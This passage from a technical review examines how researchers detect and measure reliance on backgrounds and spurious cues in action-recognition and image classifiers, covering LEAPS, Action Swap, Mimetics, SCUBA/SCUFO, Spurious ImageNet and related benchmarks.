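| Priming, no added terms | 67.9 / 53.1 | 73.4 / 59.8 | 71.2 / 58.6 |
| Priming and diversity | 74.3 / 60.2 | 81.1 / 69.3 | 76.0 / 65.4 |
| Full LEAPS | 86.7 / 68.5 | 90.3 / 82.5 | 87.4 / 74.3 |

Each of the 16 models recognized between 78.0 and 90.8 percent of the LEAPS clips synthesized from it. Judging by the examples of salsa dancing and bartending, the clips are also much easier for a person to recognize than those from activation maximization.

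The clips synthesized for throwing a ball, throwing a frisbee, eating spaghetti and lifting weights mainly showed the ball, the frisbee, the food and the weights. Clips for running on a treadmill and dancing ballet showed performers and their movements. Clips for juggling showed balls going upward, and those for dribbling showed a basketball bouncing beside a person. Stergiou and Deligiannis conclude that models can represent an action by its objects, by the performer's appearance and motion, or by both. They base this on looking at examples and do not count how often each pattern occurred.

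### Where would a ballpark come from?

Suppose LEAPS produces a clip of a batter on a green field for "playing baseball". The field could come from the model's class score or from either of two other sources.

One source of the field in a synthesized baseball clip is the stimulus. A typical baseball clip contains a field, and the priming loss rewards the synthesized clip for matching the activations that the field produced. The loss gives the most weight to the early layers, which respond to colors and simple textures.

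The verifier could also favor common outdoor colors and textures. Its statistics, like those in DeepInversion, cover all classes together, so they are unlikely to favor a baseball diamond in particular.

Stergiou and Deligiannis point out that repeated runs with the same stimulus give visibly different styles, and that the synthesized clips can contain things the stimulus doesn't show. In their best example, a stimulus for playing the trumpet, most of the instrument is hidden, but the synthesized clips still showed trumpets. This is good evidence that LEAPS doesn't merely copy the real clip. It doesn't establish where any particular background came from, because LEAPS could add a trumpet and still copy the background from the real clip.

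Other results suggest that the stimulus strongly affects the videos. When LEAPS matched activations in only the first fifth of the layers, recognition fell to 19.0 percent for 3D ResNet-50 and 15.8 percent for X3D-M, lower than with activation maximization. The researchers also found no significant differences in the objects and people that appeared when different models were given the same stimulus. The models may all have learned the same things from Kinetics, or the stimulus may have determined the content. If the stimulus did, LEAPS would show much the same clip for a model that uses the swing and one that uses the field.

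The high recognition rates don't settle this. A 3D ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the last layer's averages, and the priming loss matches those averages to the real clip's. If the match were perfect, the synthesized clip would get the same scores as the real one, even if it looked nothing like it. Recognition by the verifier is a somewhat better check, especially in the row without added terms, where the search didn't use the verifier. There, it recognized over half of the clips, compared with about 2 to 6 percent for activation maximization. However, the verifier was also trained on Kinetics and may share the inspected model's shortcuts, so both could classify a clip of an empty ballpark as baseball.

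Nguyen and colleagues concluded that their model ignored frame order after seeing its synthesized frames jump about. The coherence term in LEAPS penalizes such jumps, so smooth motion in LEAPS clips is weak evidence that a model relies on motion.

Stergiou and Deligiannis set out to visualize what models had learned, and they did not measure reliance on the scene.

### Priming with a mismatched scene

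An auditor could check whether the scenery in a synthesized clip comes from the stimulus by choosing a stimulus whose scene doesn't match the action, such as someone swinging a bat in a living room. If the synthesized clip for "playing baseball" then contains a ballpark, the ballpark didn't come from the stimulus.

The two baseball models with scores $0.9a+0.1s$ and $0.1a+0.9s$ show what this could reveal. Treat priming as a penalty for moving away from the stimulus $v=(a_v,s_v)$, and maximize

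$$w\cdot x-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x-v\|^2$$

The solution is $x^*=v+w/\lambda$, with each value cut off at 1. In the table, each pair gives the strength of the action and then of the scene in the synthesized clip:

| Stimulus | $\lambda$ | Action model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in a ballpark | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Swing in a living room | 1 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.9) |
| Swing in a living room | 10 | (1, 0.01) | (1, 0.09) |

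An ordinary baseball clip gives the same result for both models. With the living room and moderate priming, only the scene model adds a clear ballpark. Strong priming hides the difference again, so a missing ballpark would not prove that a model doesn't rely on the scene. Real priming acts on thousands of activations instead of two properties, and nobody can calculate the right strength in advance.

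The auditor should also remove the verifier. Stergiou and Deligiannis ran LEAPS without the diversity term, and the three models in the earlier table still recognized 70.4, 78.0 and 74.5 percent of the clips. Another run could keep the living-room stimulus but change the target label to "playing violin". If a ballpark appeared for both labels, it would have little to do with the baseball score.

Researchers could test this control by training one model on clips where baseball always appears on a field and another on clips with mixed scenes. If LEAPS added the field about equally often to both models' videos, its backgrounds would be useless for this audit.

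### Changing the movement in a real clip

The closest later work also starts from real footage, but it asks how a clip would have to change to get another label. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, used a diffusion model that generates a video from a first frame and random noise. Their method takes the first frame from the real clip and works in two stages:

1. Adjust the noise until the generated video resembles the real clip.
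2. Adjust it further until the classifier gives the chosen label, while a penalty keeps the colors of the frames similar to the original.

In a test with simple moving shapes, where no single frame shows the direction of travel, the method changed the classifier's answer from "down" to "left", "up" or "right" by making the shape move in that direction. This shows that the method can alter movement itself.

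The method then revealed a probable shortcut in a classifier of 60 human actions. The videos Wang and colleagues generated for "kicking" consistently showed someone stepping backward, with no kick. They found that many of the training clips showed two people, one kicking and the other moving back to dodge. They concluded that the classifier mistook the retreat for the kick.

Nobody had to suspect the dodge beforehand, and the training clips convincingly explain it. The generator is less of a concern here than in searches that prompt it with the class name. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the same clips, which included people dodging, but they gave it the same neutral text prompt for every class. The classifier's score therefore had to favor the retreat over other movements. However, a kick may simply have been harder to generate from the chosen first frames. The researchers report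 no test on real clips of people stepping backward without a kick, which would confirm the shortcut and measure how often it determines the label. The classifier was also right on only 54.2 percent of its test clips, so it had many other faults.

A more basic limitation for the baseball model is that the scene stays largely fixed, because the first frame comes from real footage. A search that starts with a violinist in a living room can change what the violinist does, but it can't easily put a ballpark behind them. Each four-second video also takes about two hours to generate on a high-end graphics card.

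## How do altered test videos measure reliance on the scene?

To measure how often a model relies on the scene, researchers run it on clips in which the scene suggests a different action from the one the person performs, or suggests nothing useful, and count how often the model gives each label. These tests are needed because a ballpark in a synthesized clip, from LEAPS or another method, doesn't show how often a ballpark determines the model's answer.

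### How much the scene gives away

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, gave an earlier version of the violinist example, in which a man sings on a baseball field. They also measured how well the scene alone predicts the action in UCF-101. They took a network trained to recognize places and trained a linear classifier to predict the action from its features. The classifier was right 59.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for guessing. Using a definition from earlier research, they expressed this as

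$$B_{scene}=\log\frac{59.7}{1.0}=4.09$$

A dataset whose scenes gave no information about the action would score 0. A higher score means that a model trained on the dataset could learn to use the scene, but not that any particular model does.

Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, covered every person in the Kinetics-400 test clips with a gray box. A 3D convolutional network's accuracy fell from 74.5 to 38.7 percent, which is still very high for clips with no visible person and 400 possible labels. They then trained a second network only on clips with the people covered, and it classified 65.7 percent of the ordinary clips correctly. So the surroundings, which include objects such as tractors as well as scenery, are often enough to identify the action. The test doesn't measure what happens when the action doesn't match the surroundings.

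### Mimed actions

Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 short YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions. They searched in several languages for words such as "miming" and "invisible", and watched hours of video to find more. Some clips show mime artists, and others show games or jokes, such as soccer players celebrating a goal by pretending to bowl. They kept only clips in which a human could recognize the action.

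The network that scored 74.5 percent on Kinetics scored 8.6 percent on these clips. In one, someone pretends to play the piano on a table covered with a cloth, which the network labeled "massage back". It scored 4.5 percent on the 584 clips with no clue from an object or the scene.

Mimed actions may also be harder for other reasons. Mime artists exaggerate, and the network was right on only 4.9 percent of their clips, compared with 9.8 percent for other people's. Some Kinetics classes, such as eating different foods, are so similar that nobody could be expected to tell them apart in a mime. But context seems to matter too. A model that used only body-pose features scored 32.8 percent on Kinetics, less than half the ordinary network's score, but did better than that network on the mimes, with 14.2 percent. If difficulty were the only problem, the pose model would probably have done worse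 on both.

Mimetics can't separate the effect of the scene from the effect of the objects, because mimed actions usually lack both. It also doesn't include the same performances in their usual settings, so an auditor can't check whether changing the setting changes the predicted label.

### Putting a person on another action's background

In 2022, Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, introduced a toolkit called HAT that makes mismatched clips automatically. Its Action Swap test works as follows:

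1. A segmentation program finds the pixels that belong to people in a clip of action $A$.
2. Another program removes the people from a clip of action $B$ and fills in the gaps, a process known as inpainting.
3. HAT pastes the person from the first clip onto the background from the second.

For every swapped clip, the auditor knows both the person's original action and the background's. *Swap human accuracy* is the share of the $N$ clips that the model $f$ labels with the person's action, and *swap background error* is the share that it labels with the background's:

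$$\text{SHAcc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=A_i],\qquad \text{SBErr}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=B_i]$$

Suppose HAT puts a person from a "playing violin" clip on the background of a "playing baseball" clip. A prediction of "playing violin" counts toward human accuracy, and a prediction of "playing baseball" counts toward background error. "Juggling" counts toward neither, so the two percentages needn't add up to 100.

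However, HAT treats the objects people handle as part of the background. It therefore pastes in the violinist without the violin, and a bat may remain in the baseball clip after the person holding it is removed. This makes the test harder than the earlier violinist example, in which the instrument is visible, and means that background error includes reliance on objects as well as scenery.

Chung and colleagues tested 74 models trained on Kinetics. Human accuracy averaged 16.8 percent and background error averaged 29.5 percent. The results also depended on how much the new background differed from the original. For one version of Slow-Only, a convolutional video classifier, human accuracy was 28.1 percent when the new background came from an action with similar scenery and 14.8 percent when the scenery was very different. Background error rose from 28.7 to 38.8 percent.

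### Results for three kinds of model

In December 2025, Zhou and colleagues used Action Swap to compare a video classifier, models that match images with text, and video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in words. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the two measures from 100:

| Model | Possible labels | Human accuracy | Background error | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
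| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.71% | 26.24% | 62.05% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.32% | 15.07% | 80.61% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.81% | 55.41% | 8.78% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.25% | 53.66% | 17.09% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.29% | 48.84% | 10.87% |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.73% | 48.39% | 5.88% |

With all 400 labels, CLIP has a lower background error than Slow-Only, but this doesn't mean that it relies less on the background, because most of its answers matched neither the person nor the background. Among answers that matched one or the other, 78 percent of CLIP's and 69 percent of Slow-Only's matched the background. CLIP also received only the middle frame of each clip, so it had no movement to use.

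Error rates vary widely between backgrounds, which the averages don't show. When the background came from a "presenting weather forecast" clip, CLIP gave that label 89.09 percent of the time and the label for the person's action only 3.64 percent. Backgrounds from "ice skating" had an error of 69.39 percent, while those from "dancing ballet" and "playing clarinet" had an error of zero. Zhou and colleagues explain that people play the clarinet in many places, so the background doesn't identify the action. An auditor therefore needs a separate figure for baseball fields, because a model with a low average error could still label nearly everyone on one "playing baseball".

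The 70.37 percent error for "cutting pineapple" backgrounds may have little to do with kitchens. HAT leaves handled objects in the background, so many of these clips probably still contained a pineapple.

### Why five options raise both measures

Slow-Only's human accuracy is about three times as high with five options as with 400, although the model and the clips are the same. The five options are the person's action, the background's action and three others chosen at random. For the clip from "playing violin", suppose the model's highest class scores are 6 for "playing cello", 5 for "playing violin" and 4 for "playing baseball". With 400 options, the model answers "playing cello", which adds to neither measure. If "playing cello" isn't among the five options, the model answers "playing violin".

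The label with the highest of 400 scores also has the highest score among any five options that include it. Reducing the options can therefore change other answers to "playing violin" or "playing baseball", but can't change those answers to anything else, so both measures can only rise or stay the same. Random guessing would give 0.25 percent on each measure with 400 labels and 20 percent with five. The effect is even larger on Mimetics, where Slow-Only's accuracy rises from 6.31 to 57.64 percent.

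Comparing InternVL3-78B's 45.73 percent with Slow-Only's 11.71 percent would greatly exaggerate the newer model's advantage. The fair comparison is with 35.81 percent. InternVL3-78B still does better on both measures, but it chose the action associated with the background slightly more often than the one the person was performing.

### More frames help more than a larger model

Increasing InternVL3's size from 8 to 78 billion parameters raised its human accuracy by more than five points but lowered its background error by less than half a point. The larger model apparently improved mostly on clips where the smaller one had chosen one of the three random options. When Zhou and colleagues instead gave InternVL3 more frames from each clip, its human accuracy rose and its background error fell.

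Chung and colleagues found similar patterns in video classifiers. Pretraining one large network on 65 million social media videos raised its human accuracy from 19.5 to 25.3 percent, but its background error also rose, from 30.8 to 32.1 percent. Models trained with fewer frames kept slightly more of their accuracy after HAT removed the people. One type of network kept 67.9 percent of its original accuracy when trained with eight frames and 69.4 percent when trained with three.

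For video-language models, the wording of the question also affects the measured error. GPT-4o Mini's background error was 51.40 percent with a neutral question. Zhou and colleagues had another model write and refine 20 prompts, and the best one reduced the error to 41.55 percent. Telling GPT-4o Mini to look only at the background raised the error only to 52.95 percent, so its answers to the neutral question already followed the background about as often. An auditor should use the deployed system's prompt, because a different one could change the result by about ten percentage points.

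### Removing the background altogether

Zhou and colleagues also trained versions of Slow-Only on 50 actions to test whether they could reduce its reliance on the background. Giving the model only the segmented person cut its background error from 23.42 to 2.09 percent and raised human accuracy from 9.62 to 23.34 percent. But, as mentioned earlier, ordinary accuracy fell from about 50 to 23 percent.

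The design almost guarantees a low background error, since a model that doesn't receive the background can match the background's label only by chance. If the model's wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 49 actions, the background error would be about 1.6 percent. This is a useful baseline because even a model with no scene bias won't have a background error of zero.

Other versions kept the background but gave the model the segmented person as a second input. The best of these had a background error of 19.64 percent and an ordinary accuracy of 52.03 percent, both slightly better than the original model's. Reducing reliance on the scene therefore doesn't always lower ordinary accuracy.

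### Cues on the person

Swapping the background doesn't affect a baseball uniform, a helmet or a batter's stance. A model that recognizes baseball by the uniform could therefore do well on Action Swap without using the swing. In 2023, Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, designed two sets of clips to separate these possibilities:

- SCUBA clips put the moving person on a still image, which can be a photograph of a place, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of wavy stripes.
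- SCUFO clips repeat a single frame of a SCUBA clip, so they contain the person and the new background but no movement.

A high score on SCUBA shows that the model can classify clips without the original background. A high score on SCUFO shows that it can also do so without movement, so it must be using something visible in one frame, such as clothing or a pose. *Contrasted accuracy* measures how often the model is right on a SCUBA clip but wrong on the matching SCUFO clip.

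A small Video Swin Transformer had an accuracy of 73.95 percent on the original Kinetics clips, 41.74 percent on the SCUBA versions and 18.17 percent on the SCUFO versions. Its contrasted accuracy was 25.93 percent, so for about 38 percent of the SCUBA clips it labeled correctly, the model was also correct when the person was frozen.

These tests also revealed a side effect of FAME, a training method that replaces the backgrounds of training clips. FAME raised the same model's SCUBA accuracy to 48.79 percent but also raised its SCUFO accuracy to 21.27 percent, so part of the improvement may have come from greater reliance on clothing, equipment and poses. StillMix, the method Li and colleagues propose, mixes each training clip with a still frame from which a single-image classifier can confidently predict an action. It cut SCUFO accuracy to 5.51 percent. Accuracy on ordinary clips was 73.8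 percent with FAME and 73.9 percent with StillMix, so the usual test would not have shown the difference.

### Could pasting explain the low scores?

A pasted person may have rough edges, missing hands or the wrong lighting, which models trained on ordinary footage have not learned to handle. These artifacts, rather than reliance on the scene, could cause some of the errors on HAT and SCUBA.

To control for this, Chung and colleagues used the same procedure to paste people onto backgrounds from other clips of the same action. The version of Slow-Only mentioned earlier was right on 75.4 percent of the original clips, 68.2 percent of the control clips, and 17.5 percent of the clips with a random background, so pasting alone evidently doesn't make the model fail.

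But this control doesn't show that the model could still recognize the pasted person, because the new background also suggests the right action. The same model scored 54.0 percent when HAT removed the people. If the segmentation program cut off a violinist's bowing arm, the model might still get the right answer from the stage.

Artifacts explain the low human accuracy more plausibly than the high background error. A damaged picture should lead to many different wrong labels, and only about one in 400 would match the background by chance, but nearly 30 percent did. Damage to the image of the person could still raise background error indirectly, because if the person is unrecognizable, the ballpark is the best evidence left. Using it then isn't necessarily a shortcut.

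Li and colleagues therefore asked people to judge their clips. For 85 percent of the SCUBA clips made from Kinetics, at least two of three workers agreed that the moving parts showed the labeled action. This suggests that most of the movements survived the procedure, but the workers' task was easier than the model's because they only had to confirm a given label, while the model chose among 400.

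Inpainting can cause a different kind of error by leaving people in the background. *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans* (2023) used HAT's procedure to remove people from Kinetics clips and found that it sometimes failed when people were small or in a crowd, so some clips still contained spectators or moving basketball players. If fielders remain in a baseball background, a prediction of "playing baseball" reasonably describes what they are doing, but Action Swap counts it as a background error.

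Real footage provides some independent evidence. Chung and colleagues found that models with higher human accuracy on Action Swap also tended to do better on Mimetics, which uses real footage of mimes with no pasting. When Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on additional clips with swapped backgrounds, its Mimetics accuracy rose from 6.87 to 10.24 percent. Learning only to handle the rough edges left by pasting should not have improved its accuracy on mimes.

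These results support using Action Swap to rank models, but they don't show that its percentages apply to ordinary footage. Li and colleagues also tested the Video Swin Transformer on ARAS, a collection of real clips with actions in rare scenes. The model's accuracy was 60.17 percent, about 14 points below its score on ordinary Kinetics clips, while its drop on SCUBA was 32 points. The collections differ in other ways, so the gap between these drops doesn't measure the effect of pasting. Still, a model may fail less often on a real violinist in a real ballpark than on a pasted one.

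An auditor could reduce the problem by pasting the same cutout of a violinist onto a ballpark and onto an ordinary park, so that the violinist is missing the same parts in both clips. If the model predicted "playing baseball" much more often with the ballpark, the missing parts alone could not explain the difference.

### Rendered actors

Computer graphics avoid the need to cut people out of footage. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, recorded the movements of two actors miming and used them to animate a 3D character. They then placed each of the 86 animations on a blank background, a photograph of a suitable place and a photograph of an unsuitable one. For a basketball shot, these might be a court and a living room. Models chose from four answers, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time:

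| | Blank | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 68.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (7B) | 39.5% | 68.6% | 32.6% |
| Phi 3.5 | 29.1% | 73.3% | 31.4% |
| People | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |

The models had little exposure to animated characters, which probably lowered all their scores. This can't easily explain the differences between columns, because the character and its movements are the same in each. Context is reasonable evidence when someone's hands are empty, so the improvement with a suitable background isn't evidence of a shortcut by itself. The drop with an unsuitable background is stronger evidence, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash it amounts to 13 of the 86 clips. In its free-form descriptions, Gemini misidentified someone climbing in front of a concert hall as conducting an orchestra. For Phi 3.5, however, the unsuitable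 background made almost no difference.

*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) rendered 20 actions with more realistic characters. It combined ten movements per action with two camera positions, seven skin tones and three backgrounds (an autumn park, a gray city square and a bright stadium) to make 8,400 clips.

Accuracy for jogging and cartwheels varied little across the three places, but accuracy for golf and celebrating depended heavily on the background. The park background made the models more likely to predict a few labels, including golf, whatever the character was doing. This suggests that scene bias varies by action, as in the results for CLIP. However, the plot shows only the best accuracy among the five models for each action and background, so similar bars for jogging don't show that every model was unaffected by the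 scene.

The rendered clips also had a realism problem. Two of the five models, including one from the same family as Slow-Only, performed close to chance on them, and the researchers left both models out of their main test. If a model fails on all rendered clips, an auditor can't use those clips to tell whether it relies on the scene.

In the main test, the researchers changed only skin tone and counted how often the label changed, for example from "cartwheeling" to "capoeira". All three remaining models changed some of their answers, but nearly all the differences between pairs of skin tones were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Some of the changes could reflect general instability. Making an equally small change to something irrelevant, such as the color of a shirt, would help to reveal this. The same procedure would work for backgrounds,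 showing how often a ballpark changes the label when the movement stays the same.

### Newer tests for video-language models

Researchers who study video-language models often describe scene bias as a kind of hallucination, meaning an answer that the video doesn't support. *MASH-VLM* (2025) introduces UNSCENE, a test for "action-scene hallucination", and a model that processes spatial and temporal information more separately to reduce it. The survey *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026) lists this separation among the ways to stop a model from inferring an action from a static background alone. Zhou and colleagues point out that *MASH-VLM* doesn't quantify how much models rely on the person and on the background.

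Several tests from 2026 keep the scene and vary the action, the reverse of Action Swap. *MoHallBench* (2026) pairs real clips with actions that the scene makes likely but that don't take place. It selects these actions partly by their pointwise mutual information with the scene:

$$\text{PMI}(a,s)=\log\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is how common action $a$ is overall, and $P(a\mid s)$ is how common it is in scene $s$. If people throw a ball in 2 percent of all clips but in 30 percent of those from ballparks, the ratio is 15 and the PMI is positive. An action that is common everywhere, such as standing, would have a PMI near zero. Wrongly predicting that action would be weak evidence that the model relied on the scene, because the model might just favor common actions.

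This design needs no pasting and resembles the test in *Learning to Deny*, where most models did much worse when the expected action was missing. But a model can also fail such a test because it tends to accept any plausible description, so an auditor should include absent actions that don't fit the scene. If the model wrongly reports "throwing a ball" in a ballpark but correctly rejects "swimming", the scene is a more likely cause.

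*No Place to Hide* (2026) uses pairs of videos with controlled backgrounds, which makes it harder for a model to tell them apart by the setting. *CounterVid* (2026) generates videos that show a different action in nearly the same scene and uses them to train models. In an audit, such videos could show whether a model still answers "playing baseball" when the people on the field are doing something else. Checking only that the model understands the setting would not be enough. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) notes that a model can recognize the scene correctly and still report an action that the video doesn't show.

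The simplest way to change the action and keep the scene is to play a clip backward. In November 2026, *V-JEPA-LM* reported results for 1,350 questions whose correct answer changes when the clip is reversed, for instance from opening something to closing it. A model that gives the same answer to both versions must be wrong at least once. Qwen3-VL-4B did this 46.1 percent of the time, InternVL3.5-4B 46.4 percent and Molmo2-4B 41.6 percent. The largest model introduced in the paper, which builds on features learned from video, did so 27.3 percent of the time.

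These models are small, so the figures may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. A model that repeats its answer after the clip is reversed has missed the change in movement, but the test can't show whether it relied on the scene, an object, or the wording of the options.

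## How do altered test images find and confirm shortcuts?

Action Swap and similar video tests check for one shortcut that researchers already suspect, reliance on the background. But a classifier with hundreds of labels may have a different shortcut for each, and an auditor can't guess them all. Researchers who study single images have therefore developed ways to find possible shortcuts, as well as several ways to test them.

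### Splitting a class score into parts

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues such as the bird feeders in photographs of hummingbirds. They call a feature correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but can also appear without it. Such a feature is spurious if the classifier has learned to treat it as a sign of the class. It is a *harmful spurious feature* if it alone makes the classifier give the label to an image that doesn't show the object. A ballpark that changes the label only in close cases would be spurious but not harmful.

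Their method splits up the weighted sum that produces a class score. For each training photograph of class $k$, they list the contributions to the sum, $\psi_k(x)$, whose entries are the products of weights and activations. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_l$ along which these lists vary most. With $\bar\psi_k$ as the average list, component $l$ contributes

$$\alpha_l(x)=\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l\cdot\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)$$

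and the class score is a constant plus the sum of all the $\alpha_l(x)$. If some hummingbird photographs show a feeder and others don't, one component may capture that difference. Neuhaus and colleagues found such a component, and they could see the feeder in 15 percent of the training photographs.

They then synthesized an image for each component, starting from plain gray and maximizing $\alpha_l$ instead of the class score. This should help reveal weaker features that stronger ones hide in a class prototype, because the feeder no longer competes with the bird. To avoid noise, they used a network trained to resist adversarial examples.

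For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose synthesized images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A machine-learning researcher looked at each image alongside five training photographs and their heat maps, and marked the component if the image, photographs and heat maps all pointed to something other than the object. This review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained across 233 classes.

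The labeler discovered the feeder shortcut without having to suspect it beforehand. But the method needs the training photographs, and nobody knows how many shortcuts it missed. Salient ImageNet, the set of annotations used to test DEXTER, lists 630 spurious features by a looser standard. It lists none for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later chose for their test set, including "hummingbird" and "dumbbell".

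### Learning from the model's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for suspects in the images that a model gets wrong. Suppose a model misses someone swinging a bat in a living room. The swing is there, so the missing evidence is probably the field. If the model labels a violinist "playing baseball", the field is probably the evidence that it should have ignored. Their method works as follows:

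1. Collect the images that the model assigns to a class, cut them into patches, and record the patches' activations late in the network.
2. Break these activations into a few recurring patterns, called concepts, that can only be added together, never subtracted.
3. For each misclassified image, use backpropagation to change the activations in the direction that reduces the error. The model's weights stay fixed.
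4. Check which concepts this step switches on or off.

The bias score of a concept is

$$S=\tfrac12\,(E_{FN}+E_{FP})$$

Here $E_{FN}$ is computed on images of the class that the model missed. It is the share in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which the step switches it off. $E_{FP}$ is computed on images that the model wrongly assigned to the class, and is the share in which the step switches the concept off, minus the share in which the step switches it on. A concept scores 1 if the step always adds it to the missed images and always removes it from the wrongly assigned ones.

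Vitry and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, where the background matched the kind of bird in 95 percent of the training images. For concepts that scored above 0.55, the most typical patches averaged more than 80 percent background. When they suppressed these concepts, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.9 to 63.8 percent. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7 percent, so the method had found something the model relied on.

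The method worked less well on the celebrity photographs in which few men have blond hair. The high-scoring concepts correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to capture hair length and shape. Suppressing them still raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 43.4 to 53.8 percent. Vitry and colleagues suggest that small patches can't capture gender as one concept because it is spread over the whole face. A ballpark that fills the frame may be easier to capture, since most patches of grass look alike.

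The method also requires the model to make enough mistakes. If 2 percent of 1,000 held-out clips show a scene typical of a different action, the auditor has at most about 20 revealing errors across all labels. If every baseball clip shows a field and no other clip does, there may be no errors that reveal a reliance on the field.

### More suspects than anyone can test

Another way to find suspected shortcuts is to simplify the model. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced a network's last layer with one that uses only 20 to 30 internal features per ImageNet class, instead of 2,048. They showed people visualizations of five of these features, without naming the class, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest. People were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the original layer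 and 33 percent for guessing. The simplified model is a different classifier from the one in use, so an auditor would have to retest any suspected shortcut on the original.

Newer methods generate the list of possible shortcuts automatically. *SpurLens* (2025) uses prompts to generate and filter candidate cues for models that handle both pictures and text. In most of the 11 datasets examined, the method in *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) found at least one spurious attribute in more than half of the images. A given model may not use a cue even if it is that common in the data, so a long list is only useful if testing each entry takes little effort.

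### Photographs that show only the cue

The simplest way to test for a harmful spurious feature is to show the classifier a real photograph of the cue without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked nine million photographs by $\alpha_l$ and inspected the highest-ranked ones. Four classifiers labeled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala".

However, a bird feeder is not one of the 1,000 classes, so the classifiers had no correct label, and "hummingbird" may just have been the least wrong one. The photographs of bees on a feeder are stronger evidence, because "bee" is a class and the classifiers still labeled them "hummingbird". Similarly, the classifiers labeled many fountains with a water jet "fireboat", even though "fountain" is a class. Water jets appear more often in the training photographs of fireboats than in those of fountains.

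The resulting test set, *Spurious ImageNet*, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people agreed that each photograph showed the cue but not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had given it the class label. One of the classes is "dumbbell", so classifiers do give this label to some photographs without a dumbbell, as Google's images of weightlifters' arms suggested. However, the cue in these photographs may be something other than arms.

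For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues calculated the AUC, here the probability that a real photograph of the object gets a higher class probability than a photograph of the cue alone. A network that ignores the cue should score close to 1. The table shows the average over the 100 classes:

| Network | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained first on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 |
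| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection and has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders, which probably explains part of the improvement. Ordinary accuracy does not reliably predict these scores. ResNet101 was more accurate than ResNet50 on the standard test (82.8 compared with 81.2 percent), but its average AUC was much lower (0.748 compared with 0.851).

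The AUC measures how well the network's confidence in the label "hummingbird" separates real hummingbirds from feeders, not how often the label is wrong. A network could label every feeder "hummingbird" and still score 1 if it were slightly more confident about real hummingbirds. Counting the wrong labels wouldn't show how often the network mislabels feeders in general, because the researchers chose photographs that at least two classifiers had already mislabeled.

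They also changed the network itself by removing the marked components' positive contributions to the class scores. For the network they had searched, the average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The marked components had therefore raised the scores of the cue photographs, but recognizing the objects mostly didn't depend on those components.

### Same object, different background

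Photographs of the cue alone don't show what happens when the object is also present. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut out the object in each of 4,050 test photographs and pasted it onto other backgrounds. To test a network with 1,000 labels, an auditor can add up the probabilities of the labels in each group, as *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) does for 24 classifiers.

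The two main versions differ only in where the new background comes from. In Mixed-Same, it comes from another photograph of the same group, and in Mixed-Rand from a random group. Both involve cutting and pasting, so Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by the *background gap*, the difference in accuracy between the two:

| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
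| MobileNet-v3s | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine groups | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

ResNet-50 loses about 20 points of accuracy when the original backgrounds are replaced with random ones, but it loses 14 points even in Mixed-Same, where the new background still suggests the right answer. Only the remaining 6 or so points measure the effect of the background's group. Without Mixed-Same as a control, an auditor would have attributed all 20 points to the group, more than three times its measured effect.

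In the last two rows, two versions of the same architecture have almost the same accuracy on the original images but very different gaps. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain the difference by the number of training images and the narrower classes in the full ImageNet, but neither accounted for most of it.

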